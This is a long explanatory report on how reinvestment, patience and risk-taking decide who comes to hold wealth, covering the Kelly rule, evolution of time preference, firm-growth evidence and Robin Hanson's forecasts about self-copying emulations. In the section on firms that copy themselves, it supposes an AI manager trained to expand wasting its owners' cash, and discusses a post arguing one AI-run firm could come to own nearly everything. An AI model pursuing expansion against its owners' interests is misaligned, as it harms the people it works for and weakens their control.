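Evstigneev and colleagues also compared the theory with data on 16 companies that stayed in the Dow Jones index from 1981 to 2006. In every year, companies that paid a larger share of the group's dividends had a larger share of its market value, as the theory predicts. The gap between actual and predicted values narrowed in most years but widened in 7 of 25. They call the test preliminary, and it includes only companies that survived. Other theories of share prices would also predict that companies that pay more dividends are worth more.

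### When investors also choose how much to save

The case for the Kelly rule is much weaker when investors choose how much to save as well as how to invest it. Alvaro Sandroni in 2000 and Blume and Easley in 2006 studied investors who plan both over an unlimited future. The clearest results are for economies with complete markets, where people can buy a claim on every possible outcome, and with total output that stays between fixed limits. In these economies, survival depends on patience and accurate beliefs, not on aversion to risk.

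In Blume's derivation, each investor values an extra unit of consumption in some future state according to how far it discounts that date, how likely it thinks the state is, and how much it will already be consuming. Investors trade until the ratio of their valuations is the same for every date and state. If two investors are equally patient and have accurate beliefs, the value of an extra unit to one when it is consumed, relative to its value to the other, depends only on their starting wealth. Neither can be driven out of the market, however cautious it is. If one is less patient or has less accurate beliefs, that relative value drifts without limit and that investor's consumption falls towards zero.

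In terms of the discount rate, the survivor is the investor with the lowest value of

ρ + (the growth lost through inaccurate beliefs).

Suppose the economy flips one coin a year, and the coin lands heads 60% of the time. An investor who discounts at 1% but believes the coin is fair has a total of just over 3%, because the mistaken belief adds about 2 percentage points to the discount rate. That investor eventually loses everything to one who knows the true odds and discounts at 2.9%.

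Cautious investors earn less on their safer portfolios, but they survive because they choose to consume a smaller fraction of their wealth. In an economy that doesn't grow, the two effects cancel out. Saving is fixed in Blume and Easley's 1992 model and in Hens and Schenk-Hoppé's, so cautious investors there can't make up for lower returns by saving more.

Growth brings θ back into the comparison, because an owner keeps pace with a growing economy only if it earns at least ρ + θg. The survivor is then the investor with the lowest value of

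ρ + θg + (the growth lost through inaccurate beliefs),

where g is the typical growth rate of output. At equal patience and accuracy, an investor with θ of 0.5 now beats the Kelly investor, whose θ is 1.

This is consistent with Kelly's mathematics. Suppose investors with θ of 0.5 and a discount rate of 3% own nearly all of an economy that grows at 2%. Before consumption, the Kelly investor's portfolio grows at least as fast as any other at the prices they set. But the Kelly investor consumes 3% of its wealth a year, so its wealth grows at only 1%. The others consume less than 2%, and their willingness to postpone consumption outweighs the Kelly investor's better portfolio.

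Selection for accurate beliefs is also slow. Take two investors with θ of 1 and equal patience, one of whom always overestimates the average return on shares by one percentage point. If share returns vary by about 16% a year, a common rough figure, the mistake slows the growth of that investor's wealth by about 0.2 percentage points a year. Its wealth would typically take about 350 years to fall by half relative to the other's. A difference of one percentage point in discount rates would have the same effect in a fifth of the time.

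Mistaken beliefs can even help investors survive when markets are incomplete. Evstigneev and colleagues note that investors in such models may save too much because they are consistently wrong about future returns. The extra saving can outweigh their bad investments, so they may drive out investors with accurate beliefs.

The Kelly rule thus matters more for owners that cannot change how much they save. A fund that may never pay anything out, or a firm that retains all its profit, already saves as much as it can. Differences in growth among such owners come from what they invest in and how much they risk, so the Kelly rule is a better guide to which of them will outgrow the others.

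### Competing for a share of the total

An investor might care more about its share of all wealth than about its own growth. Lo, Orr and Zhang (2018), in *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion*, study an investor that maximizes its expected share against a rival that keeps to a fixed portfolio. If the rival follows the Kelly rule, the investor should too. If the rival departs slightly from the rule, the investor should depart in the same direction when it is richer than the rival, which protects its lead, and in the opposite direction when it is poorer.

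In their numerical example, a risky asset doubles or halves with equal probability and a safe one keeps its value. The Kelly rule puts half of wealth in the risky asset. Suppose a rival owns nearly all the wealth and puts only 40% of it in the risky asset. A tiny investor who follows the Kelly rule raises its expected share of total wealth by 0.4% in one round. Putting everything in the risky asset would raise it by 2.7%.

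The bolder plan would be a mistake over a long period, because money that doubles and halves equally often doesn't grow, while the rival's grows by nearly 6% a round. Lo and colleagues show that the investor with the higher growth rate ends up with nearly all the wealth in the very long run. Departing from the Kelly rule can therefore help in a contest with a deadline, or when someone is judged on next year's ranking, but only against a rival who has also departed from it.

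### Shared and independent risks

The results so far describe single investors. A group whose members take separate risks can behave very differently, because its total wealth is what matters.

Suppose a million gamblers each stake everything, every round, on their own 60% coin. After 20 rounds, only about 37 have any money left, but each of them has over a million times what they started with. The group's total wealth has risen about 38-fold, whereas the total wealth of a million Kelly bettors would have only about doubled. But after 40 rounds, there is a 99.9% chance that everyone who staked everything has nothing left.

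Blume uses this kind of reasoning to criticize a 1991 paper by Bradford De Long and three colleagues, who argued that irrational traders could come to hold most of the wealth. Their model has infinitely many traders, each betting on a separate coin. The irrational group can win because there is always somebody who has been lucky every time. With finitely many traders, the rational ones win if the betting goes on long enough.

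A lineage of copies can do better than the million gamblers if each success pays for more copies. Suppose each copy stakes all it has, and each winner uses its doubled wealth to fund two copies that bet on separate coin flips in the next round. Of every 100 copies, about 60 win and fund 120 new ones, so the lineage grows by 20% a round, ten times the growth rate of a single Kelly bettor. A lineage that starts with one copy has a two-thirds chance of dying out, but the risk is negligible for one that starts with 100.

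Competition among such lineages would favour copies that are nearly neutral towards independent risks, meaning that they care about the average result and hardly at all about how much results vary. It would not favour complete neutrality, because there is always some chance that every copy fails in the same round.

Copies of a single AI model might fail together much more often, because they would have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. One flaw could lead all of them into the same bad investment. If every copy in effect bets on the same coin flip, a million copies are no safer than one. A lineage that stakes everything loses it all the first time the coin lands tails, and the best stake is again 20%.

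A small shared risk is enough to change the result. Suppose that in each round there is a 5% chance that a common flaw makes every copy lose. Otherwise each copy wins independently with a probability of about 63%, so any one copy still wins 60% of the time. A large lineage that stakes the fraction f then grows at

0.95 × ln(1 + 0.263f) + 0.05 × ln(1 − f).

The best stake falls from nearly everything to 76%, and growth falls from 20% to about 11% a round. A lineage that still stakes everything lasts 20 rounds on average. A single copy has the same chance of winning in both cases, so it could not tell them apart from that chance alone.

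The same distinction applies to shareholders. Someone with small holdings in thousands of firms can want each firm to scale back very little on favourable risks that affect it alone, such as a drug trial, but would want all of them to be careful about shared risks such as a recession. If one AI model managed many of those firms, some of their separate risks would become shared, so spreading money among them would protect the shareholder less.

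## Natural selection of patience in human populations

So far, this report has mostly considered wealth moving between a fixed set of owners. Among people, a saving habit can also spread through births. If savers become richer than their neighbours, can support more children and raise them to save too, each generation contains more savers than the last. Patience then spreads as height or fur colour might in an animal population, because it varies, runs in families and affects how many offspring survive.

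There is evidence from England that wealth supported more children. Gregory Clark and Gillian Hamilton studied wills from 1585 to 1638, which came from all classes, including labourers, and typically named nearly all of a father's surviving children. They found that men who left more property also left more children (recounted in Stefanski and Trew, 2023, *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*).

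Children also resemble their parents in how much they save, though only partly because of genes. Collins (2015), in *The patience of economists*, describes a study by Henrik Cronqvist and Stephan Siegel that compared identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half. Genetic differences explained about 33% of the variation in people's tendency to save. Parenting affected how much younger people saved, but its effect faded with time. If parents (counted once for each child) save 3 percentage points more of their income than the average adult, then by a rule of thumb from animal breeding their children would save about 1 point more than that average, because the genetic share is a third.

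### How much a later generation counts

Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, asked which saving habits would survive in an economy whose population grows until the environment can support no more people. In their model, a lineage grows faster the more each member consumes. Saving too little leaves descendants with few tools and poor fields, so they produce less. Saving too much also lowers their consumption, because maintaining the extra capital uses more output than it adds.

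The surviving lineages save the amount that gives the highest lasting consumption per head, which economists call the golden rule. They act as if they valued their descendants' enjoyment as much as their own, so their discount rate between generations is zero. In the textbook economy used earlier, if each lineage works with its own capital, one that follows the golden rule accumulates capital worth 6.7 years of output. One that stops saving when the return falls to 3% accumulates 4.2 years' worth and consumes about 6% less per head. The model assumes that savers can keep their property and pass it on. Collins notes in *Consumption and fitness* that violence may have prevented this.

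Hansson and Stuart left out sexual reproduction. The anthropologist Alan Rogers included it in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994) and arrived at a positive discount rate. He considered a mother who can give up something that helps her survive now so that her daughter benefits when she reaches her mother's current age.

1. At that age, the daughter can expect as many future children as her mother can expect now. The same improvement in survival is therefore worth as much to the daughter's reproduction as it would have been to her mother's.

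2. A child carries only half of her mother's genes. A rare gene that makes mothers save has an even chance of being in the daughter, so it spreads only if the daughter gains more than twice what the mother gives up.

3. If the population is growing, one extra birth is a smaller fraction of it later than it is now. Later births therefore count for less, and the discount for this equals the rate of population growth, n.

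Selection should therefore leave a mother indifferent between one unit now and two units a generation later, apart from population growth. If a generation lasts T years, the yearly discount rate i satisfies

e<sup>iT</sup> = 2e<sup>nT</sup>, and therefore i = (ln 2 ÷ T) + n.

Rogers set population growth (n) at about zero, because the human population grew very slowly until the last few centuries, and used a generation of 28.9 years from Taiwanese records of 1906. This gives a discount rate of 0.693 ÷ 28.9, or 2.4% a year. A grandchild carries a quarter of a person's genes but comes two generations later, so the yearly rate is the same. Rogers considered the result reasonably close to long-term interest rates.

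He predicted that young adults would be much less patient over shorter periods. Using birth records from nineteenth-century Utah, he calculated that a woman of 20 should discount the next five years at 5.9% a year, but the years from 35 to 40 at only 0.7%. A benefit at 40 would count for about half as much to her as one at 20. For delays of more than 50 years, people of every age should discount at about 2%.

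*Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection: Comment* (Robson and Szentes, 2008) accepts Rogers's general approach but shows that his 2.4% does not follow from it. A mother of 20 who saves for her newborn daughter waits 20 years until the daughter reaches the same age, so she is indifferent at an interest rate of 3.5%. A mother of 30 waits 30 years and is indifferent at 2.3%. If both face the same interest rate, at least one of them is not indifferent, so Rogers's condition cannot determine the rate. Robson and Szentes also object that Rogers valued all children equally, although those who inherit more have better prospects.

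Sexual reproduction may even make parents more patient. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, start with a population without bequests, where selection favours discounting at the death rate plus the rate of population growth. They then let parents divide resources between their own survival and their newborns'. Parents who reproduce sexually give their newborns half the weight that asexual parents do, so they keep more for themselves and live longer. Longer lives give them more reason to care about the future, and under plausible conditions they end up more patient than asexual parents.

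The simple rule also assumes that each individual's risk of death is independent of everyone else's. Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, find that selection favours higher discount rates when a whole population shares the risk, as in a famine.

### Exact copies

An entity that copied itself exactly, as a computer program can, would pass on all of its traits instead of half. The 2 in Rogers's formula would then become 1, and since ln 1 is zero, only population growth would remain. If the number of copies stayed constant, a benefit to a copy in 29 years would count as much as the same benefit to the original now. Rogers derived the formula for people, so applying it to copies is an inference, but Hansson and Stuart's model, which has no sexual reproduction, also gives a rate of zero. *Evolved Preferences*, a post to an internet mailing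 list, describes Blume and Easley's 1992 model of investors, which also favours patience, as a model of asexual reproduction.

A program that copied itself exactly would still have reasons to discount the future. One would be any risk of being deleted. Another would be the growth of its lineage. If its copies were multiplying by 50% a year, a copy made next year would count for only two-thirds as much as one made now, because the earlier copy would have had a year to make more copies. Such a lineage would turn down a safe investment that returned 30%, since copying returned 50%. Robson and colleagues give a further reason for caution, because they found conditions in which asexual parents are less patient than sexual ones.

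### Eight centuries of falling interest rates

If patience has spread through births, interest rates should have fallen over the centuries, and they have. Paul Schmelzing estimates that the interest rate after inflation was 11–12% in the fourteenth century and is 2–3% today. The return on English land fell from around 10% in the thirteenth century to 1–2%. According to the Ramsey rule, either slower growth or greater patience could cause this fall. But growth was close to zero until about 1800 and then rose, which should have pushed interest rates up. Stefanski and Trew therefore attribute most of the fall to greater patience.

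Their explanation rests on three observations: patience varies between people, children resemble their parents in it, and patient people have more children. Experiments and surveys support the claim that patience varies, and studies of Danish and Bangladeshi families have found that it passes from parents to children. There is less evidence that patient people have more children. In an earlier version of the study, Stefanski and Trew (2020) used a German survey that asked around 30,000 people to rate their own patience from 0 to 10. People who gave themselves higher ratings had more children, even after allowing for age, income and other differences.

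The model divides the world's population into 10,000 dynasties, each with its own discount rate, which every child inherits exactly. Parents divide their income between consumption, land and children. Because children are partly an investment in the future, patient parents have more of them. The ratio between the populations of two dynasties changes each year by the difference between their discount rates. A dynasty that discounts at 3% grows by about 28% relative to one that discounts at 4% in each 25-year generation. The same formula describes the growth of wealth when θ is 1.

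Stefanski and Trew use the same result to calculate the mix of patience levels in 1300 from the variation in modern data, which comes from experiments in Denmark and a global survey. In their reconstruction, almost nobody then discounted the future at less than about 6% a year.

When run forward from there, the basic model produces a fall in interest rates of nine percentage points, compared with nearly eleven in the data. If everyone is equally patient, it produces a fall of less than two points. Adding economic growth reduces the predicted fall to just over six points, and adding longer lives as well raises it to eight. Stefanski and Trew attribute between about half and slightly more than all of the actual fall to selection, depending on how they measure selection's contribution. The versions with growth also roughly match the rise in England's investment rate up to about 1800, although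 Stefanski and Trew did not fit them to that rise.

This shows that selection could have caused the decline, but is much weaker evidence that it did. Nobody measured patience in 1300, and the model's estimate that medieval people were impatient rests on the assumption that selection has been at work ever since. The model also requires a large effect of patience on family size. With the variation that Stefanski and Trew use for 2000, a dynasty one standard deviation more patient than average grows about 14% more per generation than the average dynasty. The German survey results are in the predicted direction but do not establish an effect of that size.

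Another strong assumption is that children inherit their parents' patience exactly. Stefanski and Trew argue that random differences between parents and children would speed up selection, because a few unusually patient children would found fast-growing dynasties, but this requires those children to pass their patience on. If children inherit only a third of their parents' difference from the average, as the twin study might suggest, the same differences in family size would shift average patience only about a third as fast. Even with exact inheritance, the most patient dynasties take thousands of years to dominate the model's population.

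Lending may also have become safer. Schmelzing's series follows the debt of whichever state was the safest borrower of its time, from Venice and Genoa to the United States, and none of that debt defaulted. But medieval lenders could not have known this in advance, and they may have charged higher interest to cover the risk of default.

Differences between regions provide evidence that doesn't depend on reconstructing the past in this way. According to Stefanski and Trew's summary of *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference* (2016), Oded Galor and Ömer Özak argue that patience was more beneficial in regions where investment in crops brought higher returns. In their account, patient people in those regions did better and had more children, so patience became more common. Consistent with this theory, historical differences in crop yields help explain present differences in how much weight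 populations give to the long term. The comparison is useful because patience is less likely to have caused differences in soil and climate than differences in wealth. However, it can't show whether patience spread because patient people had more children or because people learned to be patient where farming rewarded it.

### Wealth without more children

Today, richer countries have lower birth rates, and birth rates have fallen as countries grew richer. Among individuals, the evidence is mixed. Stefanski and Trew cite a Swedish study in which men with higher lifetime incomes had more children, and studies of the American fracking boom and North Sea oil in which unexpected income led people to have more children. But the studies of unexpected income do not directly test selection for patience, which depends on whether patient people have more surviving children for any reason. Patient people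 might earn more and still have fewer children if, for example, they studied longer and started families later.

Even if they do have fewer, they can still gain wealth. A group's total wealth is the number of people in it multiplied by their average wealth, so

growth of the group's wealth = growth of its numbers + growth of its wealth per person.

Suppose the total wealth of two groups of patient families grows at 3% a year. One group keeps its numbers constant, while the other doubles every 25 years. After a century, each group has about 20 times its initial wealth. The first group has the same number of people, each about 20 times as rich, while the second has 16 times as many people, each only about a quarter richer. The groups have gained the same share of all wealth, but only the second has made patience more common through births.

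Low birth rates among the rich would count against the claim that patience is spreading through the population, but not against the claim that patient owners are accumulating capital. Becker's theorem, in which the most patient household ends up with all the capital, involves no births. Saving habits can also spread without births when people imitate successful savers. Having few children may even help a family stay rich, since fewer heirs divide the estate, though a single heir can spend the whole fortune.

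If a program spent its profits on copies of itself, accumulation and reproduction would be the same process, because each copy would be both a descendant and a productive asset.

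## How competition among firms rewards reinvestment

A firm's methods can spread even though firms do not reproduce. A firm that earns good profits and reinvests them grows, so more of the economy runs on its methods. A firm whose methods lose money may close, and rivals may copy methods that seem to work for others. Closures and copying can change the mix of methods in an industry without any reinvestment, but expansion usually depends on reinvested profit, so expansion matters most to the argument that competition selects for reinvestment.

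### Selection without foresight

In the 1930s and 1940s, surveys of businesses suggested that managers did not make the calculations described in economics textbooks. Armen Alchian replied in 1950 that the textbook predictions could be right anyway. He imagined travellers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Someone who knew which road had them could predict where to find the travellers still moving, although none had planned the route. Similarly, firms that happen to make a profit survive, and others imitate them.

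In 1953, Milton Friedman extended the argument to cover expansion. In a passage that Blume quotes, Friedman wrote that a business that happens to behave as if it were maximizing profit "will prosper and acquire resources with which to expand", while other businesses lose resources and survive only with money from outside.

Sidney Winter objected that this works only if successful behaviour persists and profits pay for growth. A firm that makes a good decision by luck may put more money into a bad one next time. If the owners of an efficient workshop spend the profits on holidays, it stays small however long it survives.

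In a model that Blume and David Easley published in 2002, each capitalist owns one firm and can fund it only from its own revenue. In the long run, an owner's share of investment depends on both the firm's return and the owner's patience. Suppose one firm returns 12% and its owner discounts the future at 8%, while another returns 10% and its owner discounts at 3%. If both owners have an aversion to uneven consumption (θ) of 1, the more profitable firm grows at about 4% a year and the less profitable one at about 7%. Friedman's conclusion is therefore reliable only if owners are about equally patient.

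In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Winter describe a firm as a bundle of routines, its settled ways of making things, setting prices, hiring people and deciding how much to invest. The firm keeps these routines while profits are satisfactory. If profits fall too low, it looks for better routines or imitates a rival. In *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017) summarize the theory as saying that early profits pay for growth, which brings further profits to reinvest. A firm keeps its routines as it grows, so a profitable routine spreads even if nobody knows why it works.

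Later models often use the share equation from the start of this report but replace s × r with a firm's efficiency or profitability. This treats all firms as equally willing to reinvest. Most statistical tests do the same when they examine whether productive or profitable firms grow faster. The tests below do not measure reinvestment rates directly.

### Whether fitter firms grow faster

In most tests, fitter firms grow faster, but not by much. Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, in *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, studied manufacturers with at least 20 employees in France from 1989 to 2004 and in Italy from 1991 to 2004. More productive firms were clearly more profitable, but neither productivity nor profitability explained much of the variation in sales growth. Bottazzi and colleagues put productivity's share at less than 5% in most industries, and profitability's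 at about 5%. (Taken literally, their formula gives averages of 12–13% for productivity and 7–10% for profitability, which are still small.) When they averaged the figures over periods of four or five years, to give productivity more time to affect growth, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero in about half the industries.

In the same data, profitability persisted strongly from year to year but growth did not. A firm that grew 10 percentage points faster than average one year typically grew only about 2 points faster the next. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth across US and Europe*, by Dosi, Moschella and Tamagni, also found a weak link between productivity and growth among manufacturers in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, although the link was stronger among small and medium-sized firms.

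Some of the association between profit and growth may arise because growth affects profit. *Testing the principle of 'growth of the fitter'* (Coad, 2007) tried to separate the two effects statistically. In a version of the study that covered 9,721 French manufacturers from 1996 to 2002, past profits had a positive effect on the growth of sales and employment but a negative effect on the growth of value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services). Growth had a strong effect on profits. A later study of French manufacturers, *Exploring the processes of firm growth* (Coad, 2010), found that employment tended to grow first, then sales, then profits. Growth in profits was not followed by much growth in employment or sales.

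Dosi and colleagues followed 863 American firms from their start in 2004 until 2011 and found that profit as a share of sales accounted for only 1.4% of the variation in sales growth. A stronger link might be expected, because new firms find it harder to borrow and so may depend more on their own profits. Value added per worker accounted for 19–21% of the variation, but almost all of this came from changes in productivity. Firms whose productivity was steadily high grew hardly any faster than others. Part of the link between productivity changes and growth may be arithmetic, since a firm whose sales jump before it hires anyone also becomes more productive that year.

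Selection could be strong in the long run despite these low percentages. Suppose that growth varies by about 20 percentage points from firm to firm each year, mostly through luck, and that half of all firms reinvest more and so grow one point faster on average. This difference would account for less than 0.1% of the variation in growth. But if the two groups started with equal capital and the difference lasted for 200 years, the heavy reinvestors would end up with about seven times as much capital as the rest.

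The tests could easily miss such a difference. Bottazzi and colleagues compare each firm with its own average, so their method would count a permanently high reinvestment rate among the unexplained differences between firms, which accounted for more of the variation than productivity did. A more serious problem for the selection argument is that firms rarely last long enough for selection to work. Around half of new firms close within five years, according to research that Bottazzi and colleagues cite.

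#### Closing down and improving

Poor performance only weakly predicts which firms close. In the American data, 53% of the firms that closed were in the least productive two-fifths, compared with the 40% expected by chance, and 29% were in the most productive two-fifths. About nine in ten firms in the least productive fifth survived each year, and profitability had no significant effect on survival. Dosi and colleagues cite research on owners who keep a poorly performing business going because they value the work itself.

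Competition may do more by making firms improve than by closing weak ones. *Competition and Anomalies Redux* (2026) found that American car dealers made better contract choices where competition was stronger. This held, with stronger statistical evidence, when the analysis included only dealers that stayed in business throughout. Closures therefore do not explain the result, although the dealers that closed may have been the ones least able to improve.

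If most industries work like this, good methods can spread without much wealth changing hands. Firms that reinvest heavily then gain less from good methods, because their rivals soon have them too.

### Why owners take money out

Even very profitable firms usually pay some of their profit to shareholders. Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers are tempted to spend spare cash on expansion, even when shareholders could earn more elsewhere, because running a larger company brings managers more power and pay. His main example was the oil industry, which kept spending heavily on exploration in the early 1980s although the returns did not justify it. Dividends and share buybacks limit this spending by leaving managers with less cash. Debt is a stronger constraint, because a firm that misses its interest payments can go bankrupt.

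The firm that appears to reinvest the most may therefore not grow the fastest. Suppose two firms each have capital of 1,000, earn 100 and put 60 into good new investments, which are all they can find. One pays the remaining 40 to its shareholders, while the other spends it on a headquarters it doesn't need. Both end the year with useful capital of 1,060, although the second seems to have reinvested everything. If the headquarters is expensive to run, the second firm will grow more slowly from then on.

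The first firm's shareholders also have 40 to invest in other firms. If they invest it, their wealth grows by the full 10%. A dividend slows the growth of an owner's wealth only if the owner spends it, so patient owners may do best by holding firms that pay out a lot. Selection among firms and selection among owners can therefore favour different behaviour. Tax and company law also affect payouts.

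The race to build data centres for AI shows how hard it is to observe selection for reinvestment. Large technology companies are using profits from older businesses to buy chips and buildings, which shows that retained profit can pay for very fast expansion when managers see an opportunity. But some capital spending only replaces worn-out equipment, so not all of it counts as reinvestment. If a company spends 100 a year on chips that last five years, from the sixth year it must spend 100 a year just to keep the same number running. Companies can also borrow to build, which adds to their assets but not immediately to their wealth.

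Selection for reinvestment means that companies with a lasting habit of reinvesting come to hold more of the capital. A surge in spending does not show that this is happening. A company that cuts its share buybacks to pay for data centres has changed its behaviour, but whether it ends up with more of the capital depends on returns that may take years to arrive. If several companies build for the same customers, the one that invests most could lose the most.

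### Copying the neighbours

Imitation can spread a saving habit faster than growth can, but the habit it spreads may differ from the one growth would favour. *Emergent inequality and endogenous dynamics in a simple behavioral macroeconomic model* (Asano, Kolb and colleagues, 2019) simulates 100 households that earn the same wage but save different shares of their income. From time to time, each household looks at its neighbours and adopts the saving rate of the one that consumes the most, give or take up to one percentage point. The model uses consumption because a neighbour's new car is easier to see than the neighbour's savings.

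The result depends on how often households copy each other. A household that stops saving can consume more immediately, while its capital takes years to run down. If households copy often, they see the high consumption before the decline that follows, and saving falls towards zero. If they copy rarely, savers have time to become rich enough to consume more than the spenders do, so higher saving spreads. As long as the interval is not too long, the typical saving rate is approximately

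s = (1 − e<sup>−δτ/2</sup>) ÷ (2 − e<sup>−δτ/2</sup>),

where s is here a share of all income, including wages, τ is the average time between a household's changes and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. If 5% wears out each year, households that copy every 10 years save about 18% of their income, and those that copy every 50 years save about 42%. Households that planned ahead would save the same amounts with discount rates of about 9% and 1%. Nobody in the model plans ahead, but infrequent copying has the same effect as patience.

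When the interval exceeds about 250 years, the population splits into rich households that save around 90% of their income and poor ones that save around 5%. Households move between the groups. Total saving averages close to 50% of income, the golden-rule rate in this economy. In larger networks, the split occurs at shorter intervals.

Saving never rises to 100%, because a household that saved everything would consume nothing and nobody would copy it, however rich it became. Selection through growth, by contrast, would favour that household. Copying also limits saving when many households are rich, because returns are then low and a household that switches to a low saving rate can afford a burst of spending, which its neighbours imitate.

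Asano and colleagues intended the model to make a conceptual point, so its numbers are not estimates for real households, but a similar process might operate among firms. Managers who copied the rival that paid the largest dividends could end up investing too little, whereas copying the fastest-growing rival would push them towards reinvestment.

### Firms that can copy themselves

Human firms are hard to copy because much of what makes them successful is in the heads of their staff. Rivals can see a firm's prices and products but not this knowledge, and even the firm may fail to reproduce a good branch in another city. In a 2025 essay on fully automated firms, Patel drew on the writer Gwern Branwen to argue that this is why the best companies have not cloned themselves into every market. AI workers and managers would be software, so a firm could copy a successful team along with everything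 it had learned. The team's routines would then persist almost exactly, as Winter's objection requires.

AI-run firms could also expand faster. Where a firm now has to hire and train thousands of people to grow, an AI-run firm might need only more computing power and whatever buildings and machines the work requires. Profits could then turn into growth much sooner, so the weak relationship between profits and growth in today's data may not hold for AI-run firms.

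AI management might also reduce Jensen's problem. An AI manager might have no interest in a large salary or a grand headquarters, and owners could test a copy of it before giving it control of any money. However, an AI trained to expand its firm might waste cash much as an ambitious human manager would, so owners would still have to make sure it pursued their interests.

*If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate...*, a LessWrong post, draws the much stronger conclusion that one firm would come to own nearly everything. It assumes that all investors use the same powerful AI. It argues that AI-run firms can copy their managers and so never become too large to run well, which lets the fastest-growing firm keep entering new markets.

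The conclusion does not follow from copying alone. Without a limit on size, a large firm could grow at the same percentage rate as a small one, but to take over, it would have to keep growing faster. In the post, the first differences between firms come from luck, which does not normally last. A lasting lead would need another source, and the post mentions one, the cost of entering the market for advanced chips. A critical comment adds that a very large firm could influence laws or use monopoly power to squeeze others. Either would make returns rise with size, so the early leader's share would keep growing.

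Exact copying could also help rivals. If a successful firm can keep its software secret, it can expand while others cannot match its returns. If the software leaks or anyone can buy it, returns become more similar across firms. Growth would then depend mainly on the share of profit each firm reinvested, so selection for reinvestment could become stronger even as the advantage of better managers disappeared.

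## Robin Hanson's forecasts for emulations and long-lived funds

Since the 1990s, Robin Hanson has been forecasting the effects of selection for reinvestment. Some of his forecasts concern emulations, or ems, which are software copies of particular human brains, and others concern investment funds that outlive their founders and keep almost everything they earn. In both cases, he expects wealth to concentrate among those who grow it fastest over the long run.

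### Workers who copy themselves

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) starts from the idea that engineers might learn to model small parts of a brain, such as single cells, before anyone understands how the whole brain thinks. They could then scan a brain and run it on a computer, much as programmers can move old software to a new machine without understanding it. The resulting emulation, or "em", would be ready to work at once, and so would every copy of it.

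Hanson gives the example of an em contract lawyer who is happy to be copied as long as each copy would find its life worth living. A lender pays for the copy's hardware, and the copy repays the loan from its fees. As long as fees more than cover the loan and the minimum the copy would accept to live on, the lawyer keeps agreeing to more copies. A few such ems are enough to push fees down to the lowest level any of them will accept. The total number of lawyers rises, but many other lawyers lose their work, and a large fraction of those who remain are copies of one person. If no em's preferences stop the process, wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running an em.

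Hanson expected falling wages to favour capable ems who value life even when it is hard, and lenders to speed this up by looking for them. Over many rounds of copying, selection would favour lineages that earned the highest long-term return on everything they paid for, including copies, training and rest. Ems that were too reluctant to copy themselves would lose ground, while those that made copies for their own sake would have more descendants for a while but eventually fall behind in both wealth and numbers. Ems would still take leisure where it improved their work enough to cover its cost.

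He also expected selection to favour ems willing to create a copy with a small chance of a large payoff, even though the copy would probably run out of money and lose its hardware. This fits the earlier finding that lineages of copies gain from being nearly risk-neutral about independent risks. In a footnote, Hanson suggested that a lineage would come to value wealth in proportion to its amount, up to nearly all the wealth in the world, and that this implies roughly logarithmic values over short periods. The upper limit discourages the ruinous all-or-nothing bets described earlier, because enormous wins count for much less when no lineage can own more than the whole world.

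In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson extended the scenario to a whole society, which he thought might arrive within about a century. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), quotes him as expecting the analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30% of future situations if its main assumptions hold, and at least 10% overall.

### An economy that doubles every month

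The book assumes that the em economy would double every month, whereas today's economy takes about fifteen years to double. This assumption rests partly on how fast machines could reproduce themselves. Hanson estimated that a machine shop takes one to three months to make machines equivalent to its own. He also cited a 3D printer that could print half its own parts in about three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks.

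Hanson also extrapolated from history. Economic growth sped up greatly when farming replaced foraging, and again when industry replaced farming. Another jump of similar proportions would cut the economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. He called this a weak clue.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib (2016) that zoning, scarce resources and any essential task that ems did badly would prevent such growth. He wrote that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. Hanson replied, as quoted in a second Econlib piece (2016), that people could have made the same argument before farming and industry. He said that obstacles had delayed those changes but not stopped them, and that a city or nation that removed the obstacles to an em economy might quickly dominate the world. Caplan answered that monthly doubling would require overcoming obstacles at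 an accelerating pace, and he put its probability at no more than one in a million even if ems existed.

Hanson's figures for machines show how fast factories could multiply if materials, chips and power always arrived on time. They are little help in estimating how fast mines, chip plants and power stations could multiply, and the slowest-growing essential input limits everything else. If power stations could only double every year, the economy could not double every month for long. Two historical jumps are also a small sample. But Caplan gives no calculation for his one-in-a-million estimate, and Hanson is right that past growth rates were a poor guide to later ones.

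One of Caplan's readers asked what all this output would be for. Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling and buildings. Most of the growth would therefore be in productive capital.

If owners keep to fixed reinvestment rates, how fast selection works depends mainly on how often capital doubles. In the first worked example, the saver reinvested 90% while everyone else reinvested 50%, and needed 115 years to reach half of all wealth. Fully reinvested capital would double about 17 times in that period. If it doubled monthly, the saver would reach half in 17 months. With capital still doubling monthly but everyone else reinvesting 80%, the saver would need about five and a half years.

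Hanson expected the em era to last only a year or two of calendar time, and he thought something even stranger would probably follow. Ems running a thousand times faster than people would live through a thousand years in each calendar year. So on his assumptions, only a large difference in reinvestment could decide who owned most of the em economy.

### Who does the reinvesting

Hanson calls ems copied from the same person a clan, and Alexander quotes his view that clans are "a natural candidate unit for finance". But an em on a subsistence wage has almost nothing to reinvest, and the profit from its work goes to whoever owns or financed its hardware. A clan could supply half of the world's lawyers and own hardly any of the world's wealth. Such a clan would have spread because lenders and employers chose it, without needing to save.

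A clan of copies could accumulate wealth if it kept its fees above the cost of running a copy. Hanson suggested that some clans would limit their numbers to keep fees high, as a software company charges more than the cost of a download to recover its development costs. The members would also have to pool their money. He expected some clans to be very loyal and others to fight constantly, so they might differ greatly in their ability to pool it.

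Firms are another candidate. Hanson argues, in a passage Caplan quotes in Econlib, that productive firms could displace others by copying whole teams, much as Patel argues for AI-run firms. But the firms' owners would still decide how much profit to reinvest.

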